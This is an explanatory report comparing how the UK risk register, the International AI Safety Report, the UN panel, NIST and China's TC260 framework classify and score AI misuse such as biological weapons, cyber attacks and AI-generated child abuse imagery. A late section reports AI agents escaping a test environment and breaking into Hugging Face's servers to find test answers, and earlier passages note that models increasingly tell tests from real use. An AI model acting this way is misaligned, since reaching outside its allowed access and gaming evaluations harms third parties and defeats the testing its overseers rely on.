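# How governments classify and rank AI misuse risks: biological weapons, cyber attacks and AI-generated child sexual abuse material

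## What counts as misuse, and who assesses it for governments

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an artificial intelligence system to cause harm. Since 2023, governments and government-sponsored scientific panels have published reports that sort these harms into categories. A few governments also score threats by how likely they are and how much damage they would do. Cyber attacks, AI-generated sexual abuse images of children, and help with biological weapons are different enough from one another to test any such scheme.

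No AI-assisted pandemic has happened. Concern about one rests on tests of what AI models can explain and on reasoning about who might use the explanations. Evidence of cyber attacks using AI is growing, and the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that criminal groups and attackers associated with states actively use AI in their operations. People already use AI to make large numbers of child sexual abuse images, and the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by forty experts, finds that such material now circulates more often on the internet. Officials ranking these threats have to weigh a possible catastrophe that has not occurred against crimes that already have victims.

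### What the terms mean

Most official work concerns general-purpose AI: models and systems that can do many kinds of task, such as writing text or code and making images. Bengio and colleagues also include models that predict the structure of many kinds of biological molecule, such as AlphaFold 3, because scientists can adapt one such model to several jobs.

Intention separates misuse from other AI harms. If a chatbot invents a drug dose and a patient takes it, the system has malfunctioned, whereas a fraudster who has the same chatbot write letters to pensioners is misusing it. The output alone is therefore often not enough to identify misuse. A list of flaws in a company's software is as useful to engineers repairing them as to thieves exploiting them. As a result, Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes, restrictions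 on harmful cyber uses can also slow down defenders.

A biological weapon is a disease-causing organism or a toxin, together with a means of delivering it, used to harm humans, animals or plants. An attacker has to obtain the agent, produce enough of it and spread it, and much of that is physical work. AI can supply information, including expert-level laboratory instructions, but Bengio and colleagues find it hard to judge how far material barriers still hinder attackers. Officials often group biological weapons with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones as CBRN.

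A cyber attack is an attempt to break into, disrupt or damage a computer system, or to steal the data on it. AI can find the flaws that let attackers in, and it can write malicious code. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), AI can also launch attacks automatically, which makes them faster and lets less skilled people carry them out.

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is material that depicts the sexual abuse of a child. AI-generated CSAM is CSAM that someone makes or alters with AI. An offender may manipulate an ordinary photograph of a real child, such as a girl at school, or use a model to depict a child who does not exist. The model's output is itself the abuse material, so the offender does not need a further step such as growing a pathogen or breaking into a network.

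For biological weapons and cyber attacks, by contrast, the model is one input among several, so assessors measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other means they already have. In a hypothetical test, 20 in 100 novices with an internet connection finish a laboratory task, and 30 in 100 finish it when they also have a chatbot. The uplift is ten percentage points. The 30 alone would overstate the chatbot's effect, because it includes what novices could do with a search engine. Uplift also depends on the baseline, since novices who already have last year's chatbot may gain very little from this year's. Official methods are still being developed, and NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is taking comments on a draft guide to evaluating uplift until 22 February 2027. For synthetic imagery, there is little doubt that AI tools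 provide uplift. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes the finding that accessible tools have substantially lowered the barrier to making harmful content at scale.

How much a developer can do about misuse depends on who holds the model. The developer of an open-weight model has published its parameters, or weights, which are the numbers set in training that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone can then run the model or alter it, including by retraining it to remove its safeguards, and the developer can no longer watch how people use it or take it back. The United Nations panel rates such a developer's ability to limit misuse as "almost none". For a model that stays on its owner's servers, the panel's rating is "maximum but currently insufficient". The panel explains that many countries want open weights anyway because sensitive data can stay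 at home and no foreign company can cut off access.

Likelihood is the chance that something happens within a stated period, and impact is the scale of the harm if it does. The UK government defines both for its risk register and applies them to specific scenarios. People use severity more loosely, often to mean impact but also to describe a whole class of wrongdoing, as when they call child abuse a severe crime. The second use doesn't refer to a single event whose harm could be estimated.

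### Classifying, scoring and setting priorities

Classifying threats means sorting them by kind, and the resulting list is easy to mistake for a ranking. Scoring them means giving each one a value for likelihood and for impact. Setting priorities means deciding which to deal with first, using money, staff and legislative time that could have gone elsewhere.

Most official reports on AI classify risks without ranking them. Bengio and colleagues divide AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They discuss criminal content first under malicious use, and biological and chemical weapons last. They do not present that order as a ranking, so it does not show that they worry more about fraud than about pandemics.

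Risk scores help governments set priorities, but they are not the only factor. Officials assess the 95 risks in the British register on common scales so that planners can compare them and decide what to do first. The UK government also publishes a guide that lists the most significant risks, including cyber attacks, based on likelihood and impact. However, the guide highlights six areas for special attention because planning by businesses and public bodies would do most for resilience there. Pandemics, power cuts and floods each have an entry, while cyber attacks are mentioned only in entries on other subjects. This approach is reasonable because a government may put effort into a lower-scoring risk that a cheap measure would reduce, and spend little on a higher-scoring one that it can hardly influence.

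### Who does the assessing

The *International AI Safety Report* came out of the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where world leaders asked for a shared base of evidence on advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The report lists China among the nominating countries, but not the United States. The panel gives only technical feedback, and the writers have full discretion over the text. Their independence is limited to content, because the UK AI Security Institute provides part of the secretariat and the British Crown holds the copyright. The writers synthesise existing research, and no government has to act on their findings. They make no specific policy recommendations, as the Australian Department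 of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) notes.

A newer United Nations panel covers a wider subject. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created a body of 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and report annually on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The resolution limits them to non-military matters, so a state's own weapons programmes are outside their remit. The UN's *FAQ* states that the panel does not set or enforce rules, and that the UN does not review or approve its findings.

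Agreement between these two reports should count for less than agreement between independent reports, because the people behind them overlap. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and, with the journalist Maria Ressa, co-chairs the UN panel behind the other report. Two more members of the panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*.

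The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models itself. The government launched it at the Bletchley summit, building on the earlier Frontier AI Taskforce, and called it the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The journalist Mark Say reported in *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* that ministers said the new name reflected a focus on risks with security implications, and that they added a team on criminal misuse. AISI's own website places it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, while the government's main site lists it under the Cabinet Office. Its staff examine leading models before and after release, including for cyber security risks and the help they give with biology and chemistry. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the findings go to national security officials and to the developers, who use them to strengthen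 safeguards and make their own decisions about release.

Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, which is in the Department of Commerce. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set it up in June 2025 to replace the US AI Safety Institute. In 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most of its published evaluations use the old initials. President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI of any kind, so the new name does not limit the centre to superhuman systems.

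CAISI works through voluntary agreements with developers. It signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026). NIST's official description, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, directs the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks" and gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples, but not abuse imagery. The same description makes the centre industry's main point of contact in government and tells it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Both duties are in tension with judging the same companies' products.

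Its independence has since come under further strain. In November 2026 ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the agency that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about one eighth of AISI's. Outsiders cannot easily check the wider American arrangements either. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it had not released the framework when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared.

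Governments produce their own national risk registers, and AI is a small part of them. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of an internal assessment of the most serious risks to the country. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* notes that the internal assessment is classified, and the public version leaves out some sensitive material. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* describes the 2023 edition, in which each risk had an owner, usually a ministry, that assessed its likelihood and impact. This means that the people who know a risk best score it, but also that a ministry judges a danger it is responsible for reducing. Outside experts now review the results. The register guides emergency planners and businesses, and it treats AI mainly as a long-term pressure that can make other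 risks worse.

None of these bodies can by itself forbid a company from releasing a model or punish someone for misusing one. Those powers come from statutes, in which legislators set their own definitions and thresholds.

### The evidence dilemma

All of these assessors face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and judge. A government that acts early may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, but one that waits for conclusive evidence leaves people exposed.

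The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses the same phrase but defines it more narrowly. Its *Preliminary Report* describes the problem as being that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear, and leaves out the downside of acting too soon. Anyone who reads only the UN version will find a stronger argument for early action than Bengio and colleagues make.

Some of the delay comes from the ordinary pace of research, and some is specific to AI. The United Nations panel observes that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share, and a model may have memorised the published answers to a test. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

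The dilemma is more serious for some of the three threats than for others. People already use AI to make harmful images, and Bengio and colleagues regard the harms from AI-generated content as well documented, lacking only systematic data on how common and severe they are. They also treat criminal use of AI in cyber attacks as established, but leave open whether attackers or defenders will gain more from it. The dilemma is hardest for biological weapons, because there are no AI-assisted attacks to count and an attack would be the most conclusive evidence of the risk.

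In 2025, several AI companies released new models with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, though the companies had no proof that they would. A critic can fairly object that nobody could prove a capable model harmless, so the same reasoning would justify restrictions on almost any of them and hinder biologists with legitimate questions. The best answer is that a company can relax a safeguard that turns out to be needless, whereas no developer can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. That answer is weaker for legislation, which is harder to undo than a company's safeguards.

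Governments and developers can ease the dilemma by deciding in advance what they will do if a test reveals a given capability. These "if-then" commitments let them wait for evidence without having to debate the response once it arrives. The commitments depend on the test detecting the capability, and a model that can distinguish tests from ordinary use may not show it when tested.

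## How official reports sort misuse threats

Testers look for dangers that are already on a list, and the official lists divide AI misuse in different ways. Suppose a boy uses an app to turn an ordinary photograph of a girl in his class into a sexual image. The *International AI Safety Report* puts this under criminal content, with fraud and blackmail. The United Nations panel would treat it as a matter of children's rights. NIST classifies it as abusive content, and China's framework classifies it as a risk from using AI rather than a flaw inside the model. The category influences which specialists write about the image, which remedies they consider and which other harms they compare it with.

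### Intention first: the *International AI Safety Report*

Bengio and colleagues sort risks first by how the harm comes about. Malicious use is deliberate, while a malfunction is a system failing or behaving in an unexpected and harmful way. Systemic risks, such as job losses, come from the spread of AI across society and the economy. (The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, for large-scale harm from the most capable models.) Biological weapons, cyber attacks and CSAM all count as malicious use, because each involves a person who wants the harmful result.

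Within malicious use, the sorting rule changes from section to section. Cyber attacks have one section and biological and chemical risks another, because each is a technical field with its own experts and tests. The section on influence and manipulation is defined by the effect on the victim's beliefs or behaviour. CSAM falls under "AI-generated content and criminal activity", a section defined by what the model produces. These mixed rules make overlaps likely, and the report acknowledges that even its three main categories are not "exhaustive or mutually exclusive".

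The report covers CSAM in the same section as fraud, extortion, defamation and non-consensual intimate images of adults. This grouping is reasonable because offenders can use the same image generators and "nudify" apps against adults and children, and good statistics are lacking for all these crimes. The report calls sexual content involving minors "particularly concerning", but its table of harms from fake content has no row for CSAM. The four rows are defamation, psychological abuse, fraud and blackmail. The closest is psychological abuse, where the report notes that victims are often children.

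The grouping also affects the remedies. A scam works only if the victim believes the voice or picture is real, so much of the section is about helping people recognise fakes. In one study it cites, warning labels raised the share of AI-generated videos that people correctly identified from 10.7% to 21.6%. Labels might protect someone from fraud, but they don't help a child in an abuse image, which is harmful even when everyone who sees it knows that a computer made it. Bengio and colleagues make this point themselves, and they add that developers can filter sexual content out of the training data, a measure better suited to sexual imagery because it makes intimate images harder to generate with the finished model.

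### What "emerging risks" leaves out

The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had the same three main categories but covered more risks under them. It placed AI-generated CSAM under "harm to individuals through fake content", whereas the new heading emphasises the crime rather than the victim. Malfunctions included bias, meaning unfair treatment of some groups of people or opinions. Systemic risks included the gap between countries in AI research, the dominance of a few companies, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. None of these has its own section in the 2026 edition, where the only systemic risks are effects on the labour market and on human autonomy.

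Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the subject to "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They think careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is high, and they expect the United Nations panel and others to cover AI's wider effects on society. They left bias to others and made no finding that it had become less serious, though a comparison of the two contents pages might suggest that.

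The word "emerging" can mislead too, because it suggests harms that have yet to begin. The 2025 edition listed CSAM and scams among harms that were already well established, and contrasted them with AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks, for which evidence was only gradually appearing. This second way of sorting, by strength of evidence, separated CSAM from biological attacks. In the 2026 edition, cybersecurity vulnerabilities now appear alongside AI-generated media as risks with robust evidence. CSAM still fits that edition's definition of an emerging risk because the tools that produce it keep improving.

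*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the first edition, objects to the whole approach, arguing that reliability is related to safety but is not the same thing. For example, an image generator that makes exactly what its user asks for is perfectly reliable, but an offender can do great harm with it. How much harm depends partly on things outside the model, such as how easily a teenager can find the app and what a school does when a pupil reports an image. The narrower 2026 edition is more open to this criticism than the first, since several of the subjects it dropped concerned society more than the technology. However, it does have a section on making society more resilient.

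### The United Nations panel: areas of life

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI divides its findings into seven domains:

- AI science, advances and trajectories
- societal applications in science, health, education and agriculture
- economic implications
- security, systems and environmental implications
- human rights, information and democracy
- cultural and individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety
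- management, governance and reliability

This scheme groups AI's effects, good and bad, by area of life, regardless of intent. The security domain therefore covers both cyber attacks and the electricity and water that AI consumes.

The United Nations panel discusses cyber attacks at some length in the security domain, with a case study of advanced models that find flaws in widely used software. It places CSAM in the domain that includes child safety, and also covers it in an earlier chapter on human rights, where the panel describes protection from sexual exploitation and abuse as a right of the child. Under this framing, unlike the category of criminal content, a single image violates a child's right, so the matter counts as serious even without evidence that the total number of images is large.

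The panel does not give biological weapons their own domain. It mentions them briefly at the end of the case study on cyber attacks, saying that advanced models might help private actors with "biological or other threats". It then lists malicious use of chemical and biological technologies by non-state actors among its evidence gaps, the subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. According to the panel, studies show that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and use engineered organisms, but the size of the risk and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic remain poorly understood.

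This short treatment reflects how little the panel can establish and a mandate that excludes the military side of the subject, not a low ranking. The panel's plans may still widen the difference in coverage. Its examples of possible subjects for its next briefs include child safety, the environment and financial markets, but not biological weapons or cyber attacks. The panel can add to this list.

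### A research agenda, a checklist and a standard

Some schemes are designed for a particular group's work, and their categories reflect that purpose. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) wrote *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* for people who fund and carry out safety research. It came out of a meeting that Singapore organised in May 2026, with participants from 13 countries. Its main chapters divide safety work by the stage at which it takes effect: assessing a risk, developing the system, controlling it in use, and preparing society for failures. Preparing society became a separate chapter in 2026 because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough.

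One threat can appear in every chapter of such a scheme. Work on CSAM, for example, includes measuring how often children are harmed, filtering training data, and building tools that detect the images. A second grouping, for policymakers, therefore sorts the same research into seven policy areas, with separate areas for cyber misuse, biological and chemical security, and child safety and image-based abuse.

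The priorities under these headings differ considerably. For biology, the writers want studies of uplift and practical thresholds for unacceptable risk. For cyber attacks, they want harder tests and faster repair of software flaws. On child safety, they consider the science "comparatively mature", and the main challenges are getting companies to adopt common standards and making safeguards that users cannot easily remove. A research funder could therefore reasonably spend less on CSAM without considering the crime any less serious. These priorities are not an independent third opinion, since the writers drew on the *International AI Safety Report* and Yoshua Bengio sits on the steering committee.

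NIST's *Generative AI Profile*, from July 2024, is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI systems which produce text, images and other content. It lists twelve risks by type of harm or problem, so misuse appears next to malfunctions such as confabulation, where a model confidently states something false. The list is alphabetical, which is why chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks come first. Cyber attacks come under information security, along with attacks on AI systems themselves. Child sexual abuse material is part of a category for obscene, degrading and abusive content, which also covers intimate images of adults. NIST leaves each organisation to work out which risks matter most in its own case.

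China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) sorts risks by how they arise from the technology. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, wrote it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The committee distinguishes inherent risks, which lie in the AI itself, from application risks, which arise when people use it, and secondary risks, which are knock-on effects. The first version, in 2024, classed cyber attacks, ordinary crime, and help for non-experts with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as application risks. None of the three threats has its own heading in the contents list of version 3.0, but the preface warns that AI is making cyber attacks more automated and larger in scale. Under the committee's definitions, AI-generated child sexual abuse material would also be an application risk, as would many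 accidents, because the category covers careless use as well as criminal use.

The framework does not have the force of law, although China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) presents it as a government document. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, described it in an interview on the Chinese-language site 华侨网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), as a yardstick that regulators can hold companies to. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that contributors to the previous version included leading laboratories, universities and companies, among them Alibaba and Huawei, and suggested that the framework might become a foundation for future policy.

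### Which of them rank threats

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) defines risk as the combination of probability and severity, the two estimates that a ranking needs, but does not use them to rank malicious uses. For the sake of a comprehensive overview, it even includes some that, on the evidence, might not be serious risks at all. Bengio and colleagues similarly warn that a risk's inclusion in their 2026 list does not mean that it is likely or severe, or that governments need to act on it.

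The United Nations panel goes a little further by saying that it concentrates on some of the most pressing opportunities and risks. This is a judgement about what to include, and the panel does not rank the subjects it chose. It writes that children's rights are "of particular concern", and Bengio and colleagues similarly call sexual content involving minors particularly concerning. These descriptions are not rankings, because nobody applied the same scale to the other threats.

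The Chinese framework comes closest to a scoring system. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the TC260 committee introduced principles for grading risks in 2025, and version 3.0 has an appendix on them. Assessors can use these principles to assign a level to a risk, but the principles are not a ranked list of threats.

| Scheme | Main sorting rule | Biological weapons | Cyber attacks | AI-generated CSAM | Ranks threats? |
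|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report* 2026 (Bengio and colleagues) | How the harm comes about, starting with intention | Malicious use: biological and chemical risks | Malicious use: cyberattacks | Malicious use: AI-generated content and criminal activity | No |
| Preliminary report (United Nations panel) | Area of life | Evidence gap, with a brief mention under security | Security, systems and environment | Child safety, and children's rights | No, but selects "pressing" subjects |
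| Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues) | Stage of safety work, then policy area | Biological and chemical security | Cyber misuse risk | Child safety and image-based abuse | No, sets research priorities |
| *Generative AI Profile* (NIST) | Type of harm or problem | CBRN information or capabilities | Information security | Obscene, degrading and abusive content | No, alphabetical |
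| *AI Safety Governance Framework* (TC260) | Where the risk arises: in the AI, in its use, or as a knock-on effect | Application risks (2024 version) | Application risks (2024 version) | No heading of its own; an application risk by the committee's rule | Has principles for grading |

### Remit as an unstated ranking

An institution can give one threat priority over another without ranking them, because its remit determines what its staff measure. The staff publish charts and findings, which ministers and journalists then discuss. The institution publishes no such material on threats outside its remit, and after a few years those threats can look less important simply because less is known about them.

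When Peter Kyle, then UK technology secretary, announced the AI Security Institute's change of name in February 2025, the government gave chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of the risks that concerned it. It said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The new criminal misuse team was to work with the Home Office, and its subjects included the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images.

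The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London organisation that researches the social effects of data and AI, objected that the UK's AI Security Institute no longer covered bias and might leave a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed. Biased software can deny someone a job or a loan without any criminal or foreign state being involved. Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, said that the AI Security Institute's work would not change and that its sharper focus would protect citizens from people who wanted to use AI against them.

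The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which presents two years of results from tests of more than 30 systems, gives each side something. Its authors list six areas of testing:

- cyber capabilities
- chemistry and biology
- autonomy skills, such as carrying out AI research
- loss of control
- safeguards
- societal impacts

The institute therefore still studies societal impacts under its new name. Its research covers whether models can persuade people, how many people turn to them for emotional support, and how far users trust AI agents with tasks such as transferring assets. Bias is not among the areas it studies, so the critics were right about their main concern, though Kyle's assurance is more accurate for the rest of the programme.

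The tests measure what models can do and how hard it is to get past their safeguards. Staff ask models written questions in biology and chemistry and compare their answers with those of people with doctorates. They also give models hacking tasks of increasing difficulty and run uplift studies with human participants. They warn against reading the results as a forecast. A rising line on one of their charts shows greater capability, which is only one factor in how likely an attack is.

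There is no such line for CSAM, although the government named child sexual abuse when it explained the institute's new name. One reason is that the institute mainly tests large language models, which produce text, while offenders make abuse images with image and video generators. Another is that a tester who got a model to produce the images would ordinarily be committing an offence. The American centre's official examples of risks also omit CSAM.

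The *Frontier AI Trends Report* has graphs for biology and hacking but nothing comparable for AI-generated child sexual abuse material, although that crime is already common. This does not show that British officials care less about abused children than about biology. Other bodies count the images, including the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity whose figures the United Nations panel uses, and it makes sense for specialists to divide the work. But the omission could mislead anyone who treats the report as a guide to the worst AI risks.

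### Acts that fit badly

A criminal might clone an executive's voice, call the company's IT department, talk an administrator into giving up a password and use it to steal customer records. The company would see this as one cyber attack, but the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, splits it across three sections, with the cloned voice under criminal content, the deception under manipulation and the data theft under cyber attacks. The section on cyber attacks excludes phishing and other attacks that rely purely on tricking people, except in a table that includes them for comparison. According to that table, which contains the report's firmest judgement about AI's effect on crime, AI has very likely contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes, but its contribution to the theft of data and passwords appears limited. A reader interested only in cyber attacks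 as the report defines them would therefore miss the type of attack in which AI has probably made the most difference. NIST avoids this problem by classifying phishing under information security.

Few of the schemes have an obvious place for planning a conventional attack. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* that four widely used AI platforms had produced feasible information for such attacks. Bengio and colleagues have a section on criminal activity, but they limit it mainly to fake content, which does not include attack plans. None of the seven policy areas in the Singapore Consensus covers them either. NIST's category for dangerous, violent or hateful content comes closer, since it includes recommendations to carry out illegal activities. The first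 Chinese framework mentioned terrorism among the crimes that AI could assist.

Bombings and shootings are left out because a report on frontier AI capabilities concentrates on what new models might make possible for the first time, and people have long carried out such attacks without AI. Biological weapons also get more attention because a single attack could kill far more people. Neither reason shows that AI help with conventional attacks is rare or harmless. A list that begins with the most extreme weapons can easily miss attacks that are less deadly but more likely.

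In July 2026, AI agents broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack and had weakened the guardrails that normally make them refuse. The models escaped the test environment and entered Hugging Face's servers to look for the test answers. Early accounts mentioned one or two agents. The research organisation METR later found that about 700 had taken part over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*.

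Bengio and colleagues classify cyber attacks as malicious use, but their definition of a malfunction fits this break-in better because nobody at OpenAI wanted it. OpenAI's technical report on the incident also refers to "unexpected model behavior." Still, the incident does not fit neatly into either of the two sections on malfunctions. One covers unreliable systems, but these agents were very good at what they were doing. The other covers loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues limit to cases with no clear way of regaining it, and Hugging Face shut the agents out within days. The incident also began with a human decision to weaken the guardrails, which was neither malicious nor a fault in the model.

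Another weakness of sorting by intention is that it requires knowing who was responsible. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing where it had come from, and reported it to law enforcement. Five days later, OpenAI confirmed that its own models had done it. A careful analyst would probably have recorded a crime at first, and would then have had to move the same event into another category. The United Nations panel's security domain, which includes both cyber attacks and loss of control, would have covered the incident from the first day, as would NIST's information security category.

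Intention still matters in deciding how to respond. A malicious attack calls for a police investigation, whereas the July break-in called mainly for better containment of models during tests. The break-in is still relevant to misuse, because one lesson OpenAI's staff draw from it is that attackers may also adopt groups of autonomous agents. As late as February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported a general-purpose AI system carrying out a real cyber attack from start to finish. The July break-in is among the clearest demonstrations so far of what such an attack could look like, but a count of malicious attacks alone would leave it out.

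## How national risk assessments score threats

Unlike the international reports on AI, the UK's National Risk Register scores threats for likelihood and impact. It scores events, such as a power cut or a terrorist attack, so it does not score AI separately. The scores for biological and cyber attacks already include any risk that officials think AI adds, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material has no score.

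The UK government outlines the method in its guide to the 2026 register and explains it more fully in the *National Risk Register 2025 edition*, which gives examples of the deaths and costs that correspond to each impact score.

### Choosing risks and writing scenarios

Officials first ask experts inside and outside government which risks to include. An event qualifies if it would do substantial harm to safety, security or critical systems at a national level. Officials want a representative list rather than a complete one, because many emergencies have the same consequences and a plan for one will often work for another. A hospital that can run for a week without its computers can do so whether criminals, a foreign state or a faulty software update shut them down. This kind of planning also depends little on whether a person or an AI model wrote the malicious code.

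The department that owns a risk then describes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible form of the event after officials exclude highly unlikely variants. In the pandemic scenario, up to half the population develops symptoms. The river flooding scenario is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. The government wants scenarios demanding enough to test people's preparations, but not so extreme that preparing for them would be disproportionate. It doesn't predict that either event will happen in the form described.

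A score depends heavily on the scenario behind it. The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, a companion document on long-term problems, reports that 43% of UK businesses experienced cyber attacks within a year. The register puts the likelihood of cyber attacks on infrastructure at only 5–25% over two years. The figures are compatible because the 43% can include attacks that affected only the firm, while the register's figure is for an attack serious enough to matter nationally.

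Much of the concern about AI and biological weapons is that AI might help a small group cause a pandemic. An assessor who sets aside unlikely variants of a threat could reasonably exclude this one as too improbable to plan for. The Cabinet Office's *Smaller scale CBRN attacks*, a public summary from the 2023 register, describes in general terms both a small, targeted release of a biological agent and a widespread release with catastrophic effects. An AI-assisted attack could fit either description, but the summary does not mention AI.

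### Estimating likelihood

Departments use data, modelling and expert analysis to estimate the chance that an accident or natural hazard happens at least once in five years. For malicious acts the period is two years, because attackers can change their plans and methods quickly. The same likelihood score therefore covers five years for a pandemic but two for a cyber attack.

Past frequency is a poor guide to the likelihood of attacks that have rarely or never happened. Assessors therefore estimate separately whether anyone intends to carry out the attack, whether they have the capability, and how vulnerable the target is, then combine these estimates into a single percentage. For an attack on a water company, they would consider which states or criminals want to disrupt the supply, whether those groups have the necessary skills, and how well the company protects its control systems.

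AI mainly affects the second and third of these estimates. A model that finds software flaws can raise an attacker's capability or help a defender reduce the target's vulnerability. A chatbot that explains laboratory methods may make a person more capable of building a biological weapon without giving anyone a reason to use one. Even a large increase in capability might therefore add little to the likelihood of an attack, unless there are people who have the motive and the materials and lack only the knowledge.

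The resulting percentage falls into one of five bands, and the impact score uses five bands of its own. The 2025 edition gives these examples for deaths, casualties and economic cost:

| Score | Likelihood | Impact | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Minor | 1–8 | 1–18 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited | 9–40 | 17–80 | Tens of millions |
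| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate | 41–200 | 81–400 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Catastrophic | Over 1,000 | Over 2,000 | Tens of billions |

The likelihood and impact scores are independent, so an event can score 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact. The small overlaps between the casualty bands are in the original.

The words officials use for the likelihood bands can cause confusion. In its 2026 guide, the government calls the 5–25% chance of a pandemic "High". In the standard vocabulary British intelligence analysts use for probability, 5–25% is "highly unlikely". Infosecurity Magazine used "highly unlikely" when it reported the same score for a cyber attack. The BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), an article for people who plan for business disruption, says that a pandemic has a high likelihood.

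Both descriptions follow official usage. The chance of a pandemic is high compared with the other events in the register. Nearly all of those are improbable in any given period, which is why the top band starts at only 25%. The percentage and the period are a better basis for comparing threats than the adjective alone, which could mean almost the opposite of what a reader assumes.

### Scoring impact

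Assessors score each scenario from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, taking account of how far the harm would spread, how bad it would be and how long it would last:

- human welfare, including deaths, injuries, illness, effects on mental health, and the need for evacuation or shelter
- essential services, such as healthcare, water, energy, transport and telecommunications
- the economy, including lost working hours
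- behaviour, including public outrage
- security, including effects on the police, the armed forces, the borders and the criminal justice system
- international order, including damage to foreign relations and breaches of international law
- the environment

They combine these into one impact score. According to the 2026 guide, the score depends mainly on the most severe consequences, so an attack that kills nobody can still score highly if it stops hospitals from working or costs billions of pounds. Cyber attacks usually do their damage by disrupting services and causing financial losses, so a scheme that counted only deaths would rank nearly all of them near the bottom.

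In the register, "catastrophic" is the label for an impact score of 5. The examples for that score start at just over 1,000 deaths or costs in the tens of billions of pounds. The band has no upper limit, so an anthrax release that killed 2,000 people would get the same score as a pandemic that killed 200,000.

The assessors also concentrate on harm within the UK, even when an event begins abroad. This is sensible for a document that helps British councils and hospitals prepare, but it makes the register a less useful guide to global dangers. Assessors would score an engineered disease that killed millions of people elsewhere mainly on its effects on Britain.

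In addition to the seven dimensions, departments record in words whether a scenario would disproportionately harm vulnerable groups. Two events with the same impact score could therefore differ greatly in how much of the harm fell on children.

### Expert challenge and the matrix

Experts from industry, charities, universities and local organisations review the department's work. They can add evidence, point out uncertainty and question an impact score that looks inconsistent with others. Checking for consistency is important because different departments score different risks, and one might rate an impact "significant" that another would rate "moderate".

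Each score also has a confidence rating, which reflects the quality of the evidence, the assumptions in the analysis and outside events that could change the score. In the full register, each risk has a small chart with a dot for the score and lines extending from it to show the uncertainty.

Officials then plot the risks on a risk matrix, with likelihood on the horizontal axis and impact on the vertical axis. The scales are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the value instead of adding a fixed amount. Events in each likelihood column are about five times as likely as those in the column to its left. A linear scale would crowd most of the risks into one corner. But the bands are so wide that AI could double the chance of an attack, from 6% to 12%, without changing the attack's score.

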